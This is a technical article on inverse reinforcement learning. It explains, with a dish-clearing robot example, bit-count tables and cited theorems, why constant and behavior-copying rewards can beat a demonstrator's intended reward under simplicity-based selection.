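# Constant and behavior-copying rewards as the simplest explanations of demonstrations

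## Rewards, demonstrations and description length

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its recorded behavior. The learner looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, under which that behavior makes sense. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first stated the problem formally and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behavior. When many hypotheses fit the data, statisticians often choose the simplest. This can fail with rewards, because some of the simplest candidates contain no information about the agent's goal.

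Suppose a household robot watches a person clear a table after dinner. The person carries the cups to the dishwasher one at a time and then stops. The robot records the sequence of states of the room and the action the person took in each. Such a recording is called a demonstration, and this one is consistent with three different rewards. The intended reward, which the robot's designer wants the robot to recover, is high in every state with no dishes on the table. A constant reward has the same value everywhere, so clearing the table and leaving it dirty score equally well. A copying reward is high for whatever the person did in each state and low for every other action.

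The choice matters because engineers turn to demonstrations when they cannot write the reward down themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians and lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could state the right weights for these factors. Researchers now apply the method to language models too. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes work that learns reward models from expert demonstrations instead of the pairwise comparisons of answers used in earlier work. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model reads expert demonstrations and writes the reward as a computer program, whose length can be measured directly, and an evolutionary search then refines the program.

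### The world model and the task

The standard setting is a Markov decision process without its reward, or world model for short. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

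Adding a reward R(s, a) to the world model makes it possible to score policies. The value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (the average of V^π(s′) over the next states s′)

V and Q without the π are the values under the best possible policy, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the actions available in s. An action a is optimal in s if Q(s, a) = V(s).

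In a small version of the table example, there are two cups on the table, the person can carry one away or wait, and γ is 0.9. The intended reward is 1 for every time step that begins with a clean table, and 0 otherwise. A clean table that stays clean is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With one cup left, carrying it away has an action value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With two cups left, carrying one away has an action value of 8.1 and waiting has one of 7.29, so carrying is optimal. Under a constant reward of 1, every state is worth 10 whatever the person does, so carrying and waiting tie. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward trivial when all policies score the same under it, and their standard example is the reward that is zero everywhere.

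Abbeel and Ng mostly let the reward depend on the state alone, while Skalse and Abate let it depend on the state, the action and the next state. For a single world model, including the next state adds nothing, since averaging over next states gives an equivalent reward on states and actions. A copying reward, as the term is used here, must depend on the action because it has to distinguish the demonstrated action from the others.

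Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learner's task as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a world model. Most of the difficulty is in defining "best explains", which requires an assumption about how rewards produce behavior and a rule for choosing one reward when several explain the demonstrations adequately.

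### Two models of rationality

A rationality model, which some authors call a planner, turns a reward and a world model into behavior. The simplest is the optimal planner, under which the demonstrator takes only optimal actions. It doesn't predict how ties are broken, so if carrying and waiting are equally good, either choice is compatible with it.

People make mistakes, and a single suboptimal action would rule out the intended reward under the optimal planner. The usual repair is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, planner. On this model the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability

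π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

so that better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the parameter (α in their notation) as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose actions of high value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random. In the two-cup state above, the intended reward gives carrying a probability of about 69 percent when β is 1 and about 98 percent when β is 5. A constant reward gives it 50 percent at any β, since the two action values are equal.

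The size of the reward matters for a Boltzmann planner but not for an optimal one. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which actions are optimal, but for a Boltzmann planner with a given β it has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the model then predicts nearly flawless behavior.

When the rationality model is held fixed, the learner knows it in advance and searches only over rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioral model as a function from rewards to policies and treats the transition probabilities as part of it. Under this definition, the learner also knows the transition probabilities and how strongly the demonstrator discounts the future, and it is not allowed to adjust any of this to make a favored reward fit.

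In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what happens when the learner has to infer the planner and the reward together. Any reward is then compatible with any policy, because some planner maps that reward to that policy. For example, a person who clears the table might prefer dirty tables but always choose the actions that least satisfy that preference. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity does not remove the problem, since the simplest pairs of planner and reward include degenerate ones.

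Fixing the planner blocks this maneuver. If the planner is optimal, a demonstration of table-clearing rules out the reward "the table is dirty", because waiting would have scored better. Assuming that the fixed model is correct also makes the learner's task easier than it is with human demonstrators. Skalse and Abate point out that the standard models are misspecified for humans, whose choices depart from them in observable ways, and they prove that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. If constant and copying rewards cause trouble even for a learner whose model of the demonstrator is exactly right, human irrationality can't be the cause.

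### Measuring the length of a reward

The usual measure of an object's simplicity is the number of bits in its shortest description. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. A sequence of fair coin tosses, however, almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so the best program for it just contains the sequence. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it in a general-purpose computer language.

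A reward is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number. Its description length is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The program for a constant reward ignores its input and returns a fixed number. The program for "the table is clean" has to define "table" and "clean", unless the programming language or the state description already defines them.

A weakness of Kolmogorov complexity is that it depends on the language used for descriptions. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages, the shortest descriptions of an object differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It hardly matters for very long data, but a reward may be short, and the theorem does not guarantee that the constant is small. Armstrong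 and Mindermann note that one can always construct a language in which a chosen answer has the code "0" and all its competitors are extremely long. Claims about which reward is shortest therefore assume a reasonable language, and they call defining "reasonable" a long-standing open problem.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. No program can find the shortest description of every object, so practical methods use narrower description languages or rough substitutes. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell penalized the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, which favors rewards that are zero in all but a few states. Ramachandran and Amir observed that many real problems have "parsimonious reward structures", with negligible reward in most states. They proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favors values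 near zero, if the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it. The penalty still favors a constant reward, since a reward of zero everywhere has the smallest possible sum.

### Two rules for choosing a reward

Description length can enter the choice of a reward in two ways, and they can give different answers.

The shortest-optimal rule uses the optimal planner as a filter. The learner discards every reward under which some demonstrated action is not optimal, and takes the shortest of those that remain. In symbols, with L(R) for the description length of R:

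minimize L(R), subject to Q(s, a) = V(s) for every demonstrated pair (s, a)

A reward either explains the demonstrations or it doesn't, and making the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives doesn't count in its favor. A constant reward, which makes all actions equally good, therefore qualifies as easily as a reward that makes only the demonstrated actions best.

The two-part rule gives such credit. It comes from the minimum description length principle, which in Grünwald's account selects the hypothesis that minimizes the total bits needed to state the hypothesis and then state the data with its help. His example is fitting a curve to points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point but takes many bits to write down, while a straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors to record separately. The polynomial with the smallest total usually has a degree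 somewhere in between. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the natural length for the data is minus the logarithm of their probability, so less likely data take more bits.

Applied to demonstrations, the hypothesis is a reward, and the Boltzmann planner supplies the probabilities. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the reward, and transition probabilities, which do not. The latter add the same number of bits for every candidate and drop out of the comparison. What remains is:

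minimize L(R) + the sum of −log₂ π(a | s) over the demonstrated pairs (s, a)

Vitányi and Li derive this kind of sum from Bayes's rule in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so maximizing the posterior means minimizing the sum. If the prior of a reward is proportional to 2 to the power −L(R), the two formulations pick the same reward. Each additional bit in a reward's description halves its prior, so a reward that is one bit longer must make the demonstrations at least twice as probable to have as high a posterior. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same two terms to analyze two-part codes for transformers, the type of neural network behind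 current language models.

Even for a flawless demonstrator, with β very large, the two-part rule differs from the shortest-optimal rule in how it treats ties. However large β becomes, a Boltzmann planner chooses among tied actions with equal probability, so under a constant reward in the table example, each choice between carrying and waiting still takes one bit to describe. The shortest-optimal rule does not count that bit. Vitányi and Li make the general point that under a hypothesis that contains nothing, all the data have to be described literally.

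### Why simplicity looked promising

A simplicity rule does what its users want in at least one setting. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) considered an agent on an 8-by-8 grid with lava, water, drying tiles and a recharging station. The agent slips into the water, then detours to a drying tile before heading to the station. Avoiding lava and reaching the station would not explain the detour, but a slightly longer task description does, by adding the rule that the agent must dry off between water and recharging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the two-part rule, scoring a task by the size of its encoding plus the surprise of the demonstrations under a noisily rational planner. They report that their algorithm identifies a task from one or two demonstrations. However, the learner in the grid example already knew that the agent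 avoids lava and seeks the station, which excluded any task without content.

The broader expectation rests on a claim about rewards in general. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning is founded on the assumption that the reward function, rather than the policy or the value function, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". They did not prove it, but they had examples. In biomechanics, the principle that limbs move so as to minimize jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) explains complicated arm movements with one short criterion. Their own test worlds also illustrate the claim. In a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent occupied, and about nine in ten blocks had no reward. A few numbers are enough to specify such a reward, while a policy written out cell by cell has 16,384 entries. Later authors repeated the claim, usually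 with a qualifier. Ramachandran and Amir wrote that it "generally" holds, and Armstrong and Mindermann that it "usually" does, especially in planning tasks.

Abbeel and Ng also mentioned an earlier system that deliberately used something close to a copying reward. It had a robot arm follow a demonstrated trajectory and penalized the squared deviation from it. This works when the task is to reproduce the trajectory. It fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time, so repeating the demonstrated steering would cause collisions.

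If the goal is short and the behavior has no short description, a learner that prefers short rewards should choose the goal over the copying reward, which has to contain the behavior in some form. But Abbeel and Ng compared a reward with a policy, and a learner that searches over rewards has to compare the intended reward with every other reward that fits the demonstrations. One of these is the constant reward, which a preference for short rewards favors because it contains neither a goal nor a policy.

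## Why a constant or copying reward can be the shortest explanation

A learner might return a constant or copying reward because it has too little data. A more pessimistic view is that it can return one even with complete data. To test that view, suppose the learner knows the world model and the demonstrator's complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every state of the room. Missing data then cannot explain a wrong answer, and the most likely cause is the preference for short rewards.

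### No experiment excludes a constant reward

A constant reward fits any demonstration under the optimal planner. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) trace this observation to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the algebraic reason for rewards that depend only on the state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and P_π the same table when it follows the policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when

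(P_π − P_a) · V^π ≥ 0 in every state, for every action a

This condition means that taking a different action for one step never leads to a better next state, on average, than following π. A constant reward gives every state the same value, so all averages over next states are equal, the left side is zero, and the condition holds for every policy in every world model.

Watching the same agent in different environments helps resolve most of the ambiguity in its rewards. Amin and Singh considered a learner that can set the transition probabilities and then watch an optimal agent act. The learner first pairs up the states, giving the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. The better state of each pair goes on to the next round, so finding the best of d states takes about log d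 rounds. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. By adjusting α until the agent is indifferent, the learner can place each state on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where ε is the largest error the learner accepts.

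This procedure recovers any non-constant reward up to its unit and zero point. An agent with a constant reward could have made all the same choices, so the zero reward remains a candidate after any series of experiments. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm that always recognized indifference would misjudge some agents that do have goals, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one of them. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant, and note that in practice people usually study agents they believe to have a goal.

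Amin and Singh regard the constant reward as a superficial problem because their learner can exclude it by convention. The shortest-optimal rule has no such exclusion. In any ordinary programming language, very few programs are shorter than one for a constant reward, so the rule returns a constant reward whatever the person does and however many environments the learner tries.

### The shortest pairs of planner and reward

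The formal argument for the copying reward comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, who let the learner choose the planner as well as the reward. They too assume that it knows the complete policy, which in their setting picks one definite action in each state. A pair of planner and reward is compatible with the policy if the planner turns that reward into that policy. They construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate:

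- The indifferent planner with the zero reward. This planner outputs the demonstrator's policy for any reward at all, so the reward can be empty.
- The greedy planner with the copying reward. This planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future. The copying reward is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action.
- The anti-greedy planner with the negated copying reward. This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the demonstrated action now has a reward of −1.

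In the dinner table example, the first pair describes a person who carries cups without caring about anything. The second describes a person who values each act of carrying for its own sake, and the third describes a person who dislikes each act and always does what they dislike most.

To compare the lengths of these pairs with the length of any other, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

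1. attach the zero reward to a planner;
2. attach the greedy planner to a reward;
3. run a planner on a reward to get a policy;
4. reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward, which leaves the policy unchanged;
5. turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always outputs it;
6. turn a policy into its copying reward.

They argue that all six have short programs in any reasonable computer language. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop over the actions that stores the best one so far.

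Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Applying operations 3, 5 and 1 in order produces the indifferent planner with the zero reward. Applying operations 3, 6 and 2 in order produces the greedy planner with the copying reward, and then applying operation 4 produces the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if neither any of these chains nor operation 4 alone ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair.

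Their Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with the policy. The proof for the copying reward takes four steps:

1. Take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, and call it (p, R).
2. Run p on R. Since the pair is compatible, the result is the demonstrator's policy.
3. Build the copying reward from that policy and attach the greedy planner.
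4. The language is c-reasonable, so the new pair is at most c bits longer than (p, R), which was the shortest.

The other two chains work the same way. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy is, so it applies to a person clearing a table, a chess program, or a thermostat.

The proposition establishes less the larger c is. A reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann objected that the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grows exponentially with c, so finding the degenerate pairs among them means little if c is large. The reviewer asked for an upper bound on c but expected the central claim to hold. The later version still gives no number, and calls a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low enough.

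Another objection is that the copying reward is slow to compute with the greedy planner, which looks up the reward of every action and has to run the whole policy again for each lookup. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the programs. Their result still holds for the indifferent planner, which doesn't use the reward. It also holds for the copying reward if the planner has access to the reward's source code, because it can then detect a copying reward and run the policy only once. They suspect that similar tricks work for many other measures. Rohin Shah was more cautious in an editorial note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument. He wrote that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularization (a penalty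 on complicated models), though he found it suggestive.

A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a test that a learner could apply to the candidates. That morning, the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. A negated reward implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and a zero reward implies that he didn't care, so one ordinary choice seems enough to rule out both. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject, but that very many others remain, and many of them are simpler than the intended one. His own list contains an example that Proposition 7 leaves out, which pairs a fully rational planner with a reward fitted to the behavior. That pair passes the knife test because making the sandwich was the best action under the fitted reward.

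### What remains when the planner is fixed

Fixing the rationality model prevents the learner from choosing an indifferent or anti-greedy planner. If the demonstrator is optimal, the negated copying reward cannot explain the demonstrations, because it gives every demonstrated action the lowest available reward.

Without the planner that made it fit, the zero reward is still compatible with the demonstrations, but only because the optimal planner can choose any of the tied actions. A planner with exactly one output for each reward does not have this freedom. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) object that the standard example of a constant reward wrongly suggests that no reward can ever be identified. They point to maximum-entropy planning, in which the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The best policy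 is then unique. Constant rewards lead to purely random choices, as they do under the Boltzmann planner, so they cannot explain orderly behavior.

A constant reward can still explain behavior that really is random. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent has a goal but can't affect whether it reaches it, so it acts at random, as it would under a constant reward. Fixing the planner can't distinguish the two rewards here, because the agent's behavior doesn't depend on its goal.

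The copying reward needs no help from ties. Although Armstrong and Mindermann paired it with the greedy planner, they note that the resulting policy is also optimal for it in the long run. The reason is short. No policy can receive more than 1 per step under the copying reward, and the demonstrator's policy receives 1 at every step. Its value in every state is therefore

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

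which no other policy can exceed. With γ at 0.9, as in the two-cup example, this comes to 10. An agent that does anything else receives 0 now and at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the following steps, so the demonstrated action is strictly better in every state.

This calculation does not use the transition probabilities, so the result is the same whether carrying a cup takes it to the dishwasher, drops it on the floor or does nothing. The copying reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal in every world model with the same states and actions. This is convenient for explaining a demonstration, but it is a defect if the transition probabilities change, because the demonstrated policy remains optimal regardless of what its actions now do.

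Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention both constant and copying rewards as answers that optimal demonstrations can't rule out. In their version of the copying reward, the demonstrated action may have any positive reward in each state. This is slightly too permissive, because if the demonstrated action earns 1 in one state and 100 in another, an agent may do better by giving up the 1 to reach the state with the 100. To guarantee that the demonstrated behavior is optimal for all transitions, the demonstrated action must earn the same reward in every state.

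### Copying a noisily rational demonstrator

A noisily rational demonstrator sometimes takes inferior actions, so a reward of 1 or 0 cannot reproduce its policy exactly. A copying reward for this demonstrator must match the probability of each action.

Cao and colleagues work with the maximum-entropy version of the Boltzmann planner. As before, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). However, the value of a state now includes the bonus for randomness:

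V(s) = (1/β) · log(the sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b)

In this setting, the reward that copies a policy π is

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s)

An action the demonstrator almost always takes has a reward close to 0, and a rare action has a large negative reward. If the person carries a cup away 98 percent of the time and otherwise waits, and β is 5, the reward is about −0.004 for carrying and about −0.78 for waiting.

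To check that this reward reproduces π, suppose that every state has a value of 0. The future then contributes nothing to Q, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) and exp(βQ(s, a)) = π(a | s). These probabilities sum to 1 over the actions, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V(s) is indeed 0 in every state. The probability of each action is exp(βQ(s, a)) divided by this sum, which is π(a | s). Again, the result doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

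A small change extends the result to a case Cao and colleagues do not cover, the simpler Boltzmann planner, in which V is the value under the best policy. The change is to subtract the reward of the most likely action in each state from all the rewards in that state. The best available reward is then 0 in every state, so every state has a value of 0 and the planner returns π as before.

Their main theorem shows where this reward stands among all those that fit. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward yields both the policy π and the values v:

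r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (the average of v(s′) over the next states s′)

Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward, and setting it to the demonstrator's actual values gives the intended reward. Both choices are possible because the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. The small table example has three states and two actions, so a reward consists of six numbers. The policy supplies only three independent numbers, because the action probabilities sum to 1 in each state. This leaves one free number per state.

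Adding a term of this form to a reward is called shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that even unlimited data can identify rewards on states and actions only up to shaping. Within a single world model, the log-policy reward and the intended reward therefore assign the same probability to every possible demonstration. The second term of the two-part code is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on their lengths.

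The work of Jeon and colleagues shows how easily a fix for constant rewards can lead to copying ones. They add a regularizer to the planner so that the best policy is unique and a constant reward no longer explains every expert. They then derive a general formula for a reward that explains the expert. For the standard entropy bonus with β equal to 1, the formula reduces to log π(a | s). An agent that maximizes this reward plus the bonus minimizes the divergence between its own policy and the expert's, so it is in effect imitating the expert. This suits users who want imitation, but they can't learn from the reward what the expert was trying to achieve.

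Some simplicity rules treat the two rewards differently. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have no general consensus on how to select one reward from those that fit. They study tasks with a deadline, allow the reward to change from step to step, and invoke Occam's razor to prefer the reward with the fewest changes. This rule can count against copying. A person with a fixed goal often behaves differently just before a deadline, when another cup is no longer worth starting. The intended reward stays the same, but the log-policy reward has to change with the behavior. If the behavior doesn't change over time, neither reward changes, so the rule doesn't favor either one.

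### A bound on the length of the copying reward

Proposition 7 compares pairs, so it doesn't directly give the length of the copying reward for a learner whose planner is fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann don't treat that case separately, but a bound follows from two of their operations, running the planner and marking the result.

Let R* be the intended reward, and suppose that the demonstrator's policy is what the fixed planner produces from R*. Write K(X | planner, world model) for the length of the shortest program that computes X when it can use the planner and the world model without counting their length. This suits a learner that knows both in advance. The following program then computes a copying reward:

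1. It contains the shortest program for R*.
2. Given a state s and an action a, it runs the planner on R* to find which actions are optimal in s.
3. It returns 1 if a is one of them, and 0 otherwise.

If several actions tie under R*, the program marks them all, so the demonstrated action has a reward of 1 however the person broke the tie. For a Boltzmann planner, the last two steps compute π(a | s) and return its logarithm divided by β. Apart from the program for R*, the instructions are the same for every intended reward, so their length is a constant c. This gives

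K(copying reward | planner, world model) ≤ K(R* | planner, world model) + c

The copying reward can therefore never be much longer than the intended reward, however complicated the behavior looks, which weakens the argument from succinctness. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, the policy was far longer than the reward when written out cell by cell, but a program with access to the planner can compute those entries. The copying reward for that grid needs only the numbers that specify the intended reward plus c bits, although it may run slowly because it has to plan before returning any reward.

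The inequality does not prove that the copying reward is the shortest. The program above contains R* and adds to it, so this construction never produces a reward shorter than the intended one. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a 20-bit wrapper would make the copying reward about a million times less probable than R* before the learner looks at any data. The copying reward is strictly shorter only when the policy can be described without reference to the goal, in fewer bits than the goal itself requires. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is the normal case for humans, but their critics dispute this.

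No bound holds in the other direction, because a simple policy can come from a very long reward. Suppose a newspaper carrier drives around a town's ring road, which has 1,000 houses. At every junction, turning right keeps the car on the ring, and any other turn leaves town for good. The carrier always turns right. The intended reward is 1 for passing a subscriber's house, and 40 of the houses belong to subscribers. Unless the state description already marks those houses, specifying them takes about 238 bits. A counting argument shows that fewer than one in a thousand of the possible lists can be described in under 228 bits. The copying reward, which is 1 for turning right and 0 otherwise, takes one line of code.

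Every list of 40 subscribers produces the same driving, so even a perfect record of the driving can't show which list is right. As houses and subscribers are added, the intended reward grows without limit, while the copying reward stays at one line. A reward for staying in town is also short and would also explain the right turns. Both are shorter than the list of subscribers, so a learner that prefers short rewards would not return the list.

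## How the shortest reward changes as demonstrations accumulate

Real learners see behavior a little at a time. The shortest-optimal rule selects a constant reward no matter how much behavior they have seen. Under the two-part rule, the number of bits needed to record the demonstrations grows with every step, so the reward with the smallest total length can change as demonstrations accumulate, though not always for the better.

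### A worked example

Suppose the household robot watches someone carry a large pile of dishes, one at a time, from the table to the dishwasher. The floor has 32 squares and the person's hands are either full or empty, which makes 64 states. There are four actions, a step in each direction. The person picks up a dish on reaching the table and puts it down on reaching the dishwasher. The dishwasher is two squares across and two squares along from the table, so a round trip takes eight steps. The person makes k round trips, always walking across the room first and then along it, both going and returning.

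Let β be so large that the Boltzmann planner never takes an inferior action and chooses evenly among tied ones. Three rewards compete:

- The constant reward takes 1 bit to state. All four actions tie at every step, so each step takes 2 more bits to record, or 16 bits a round.
- The intended reward gives a point for each dish that reaches the dishwasher. Let its description take 36 bits. Until the person has finished crossing the room, stepping across and stepping along are equally good. This happens at four of the eight steps, and each of those takes 1 bit to record.
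- The copying reward is a table with eight entries. Each entry names one of 64 states (6 bits) and one of four actions (2 bits), so the table takes 64 bits. The demonstrated action is then the only best one in all eight states, which leaves nothing to record.

The 36 bits are a stipulation, and the totals ignore the bit or two that would distinguish one kind of description from another.

| Rounds (k) | Constant: 1 + 16k | Intended: 36 + 4k | Copying: 64 | Shortest |
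|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 40 | 64 | constant |
| 2 | 33 | 44 | 64 | constant |
| 3 | 49 | 48 | 64 | intended |
| 4 | 65 | 52 | 64 | intended |
| 5 | 81 | 56 | 64 | intended |
| 6 | 97 | 60 | 64 | intended |
| 7 | 113 | 64 | 64 | intended and copying tie |
| 8 | 129 | 68 | 64 | copying |

For the first two rounds, stating any goal takes more bits than it saves. The learner returns the intended reward from the third round to the sixth, and the copying table from the eighth round onward. After 20 rounds, the table is 52 bits shorter than the intended reward, which makes the table about 4.5 quadrillion times as probable under the matching prior. The person has repeated the same habit since the first round, and the learner has only seen more examples of it.

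### The general pattern

Let n be the number of recorded steps, |A| the number of actions, and h the average number of bits per step still needed to record the demonstrations given the intended reward R*. The total for the intended reward is L(R*) + n·h.

If the planner describes the demonstrator exactly, h is the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices, and no other set of predictions can do better on average. If the planner is wrong in some way, h is larger by an amount D. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the policy the planner derives from R*, averaged over the visited states. A copying reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy avoids this excess. Two crossover points follow:

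intended overtakes constant at n = (L(R*) − L(constant)) / (log₂ |A| − h)

copying overtakes intended at n = (L(copying) − L(R*)) / D

In the kitchen the person's choices contain no randomness, so h and D are both half a bit per step. The formulas give 35 / 1.5, or about 23 steps (just under three rounds), and 28 / 0.5, or 56 steps (exactly seven rounds). If the second number were smaller than the first, the intended reward would never be the shortest.

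A weaker habit delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the person steps across at a tied square only 60 percent of the time. The planner's even split then wastes about 0.03 bits at each tie, or 0.12 bits a round, so copying needs more than 240 rounds to catch up. In practice it needs somewhat more, because the description of the copying reward must also include the 60 percent figure.

Any regularity in behavior that neither the intended reward nor the planner captures contributes to D, such as a favorite route, a consistent way of breaking ties, or a bias like overrating nearby rewards. There are usually many of these. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) observes that many policies are approximately optimal for any one reward, so a reward seldom determines exactly how a person will pursue it. The usual planner treats each choice among those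 policies as independent noise. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the standard Boltzmann model and assumes that the expert's actions are independent of one another given the optimal action values. Under that assumption, the hundredth repetition of a habit takes as many bits to record as the first.

### Putting the habit into the planner

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticize the independence assumption with an example similar to the kitchen example. A person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but an observer sees the person take route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann planner given the reward still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence.

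Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate trajectories. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the expected total reward of π. The person keeps that policy, so each observed action is evidence about later ones. If the person takes route A for four days, this model predicts that they will take it again.

The same change would keep the intended reward the shortest explanation in the kitchen. Suppose the planner picks one way of breaking each tie at the start, with even chances, and then sticks to it. The four tied choices take 4 bits in the first round and none afterwards. The intended reward then takes 40 bits in total however long the recording gets, so it is the shortest from the third round onward and the 64-bit table never replaces it. The rationality model is still fixed in advance, but it describes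 the person better.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on *Overcooked*, a game where two players cook and deliver soup. The model predicted real players far more accurately than the ordinary Boltzmann model. It came close to a policy trained by imitation on much more human data, even though it adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes. They also report that in some environments the Boltzmann model predicts people no better than a random baseline. This is worse for the intended reward than being overtaken late by copying, because if the true reward and the assumed planner together predict no better than chance, h is at least log₂ |A|, and the intended reward never overtakes the constant one.

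A designer could instead encode the habit in the intended reward by adding a tiny bonus for every step across the room. Discounting makes it better to collect the bonus early, so the bonus would break the ties correctly. If the bonus takes fewer than 28 bits to specify, the amended reward is shorter than the copying table at every k. The bonus is also fairly harmless, since delivering dishes still matters far more. It can be specified briefly because the habit follows a simple rule. If the person broke the four ties in an irregular way, listing them with entries like those of the table would take 32 bits, and the amended reward would be longer than the table, at 68 bits.

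Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues handle a narrower case. Their basic algorithm assumes that no two actions in a state are interchangeable, and they relax this assumption by treating actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values. The algorithm then doesn't have to explain a choice between two buttons that do the same thing. This doesn't help with the kitchen habit, because stepping across and stepping along lead to different squares, and some task will give the two steps different values.

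### What moves the crossover points

The late takeover depends on the person breaking ties consistently. If the person chose evenly at every tie, the planner's even split would be right and D would be zero. A table with one action per state would then make false predictions. A table that allowed both tied actions would leave as many bits to record as the intended reward does, and because the table itself is longer, its total description would never be shorter.

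With β fixed, a cap on the size of rewards limits how confidently any reward can predict an action. Suppose that β is 5, γ is 0.9, and all rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Under the copying table, the value of the demonstrated action is still at least 1 higher than that of any other, so each step takes at most 0.03 bits to record. The cap affects the intended reward much more. That reward gives a point only once in eight steps, and a wrong step only delays the next point, so the action values are close together and each round takes more than 9 bits instead of 4. The constant reward is the shortest for the first three rounds, the copying reward is the shortest from the fourth, and the intended reward never is. At a β of 1, the cap also makes the copying table's predictions less confident. Each step takes up to 1.07 bits, so copying doesn't become shorter than the constant reward until about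 the ninth round, and the intended reward does even worse. Lifting the cap would solve this for a few extra bits, since a reward of 100 points per dish separates the action values clearly.

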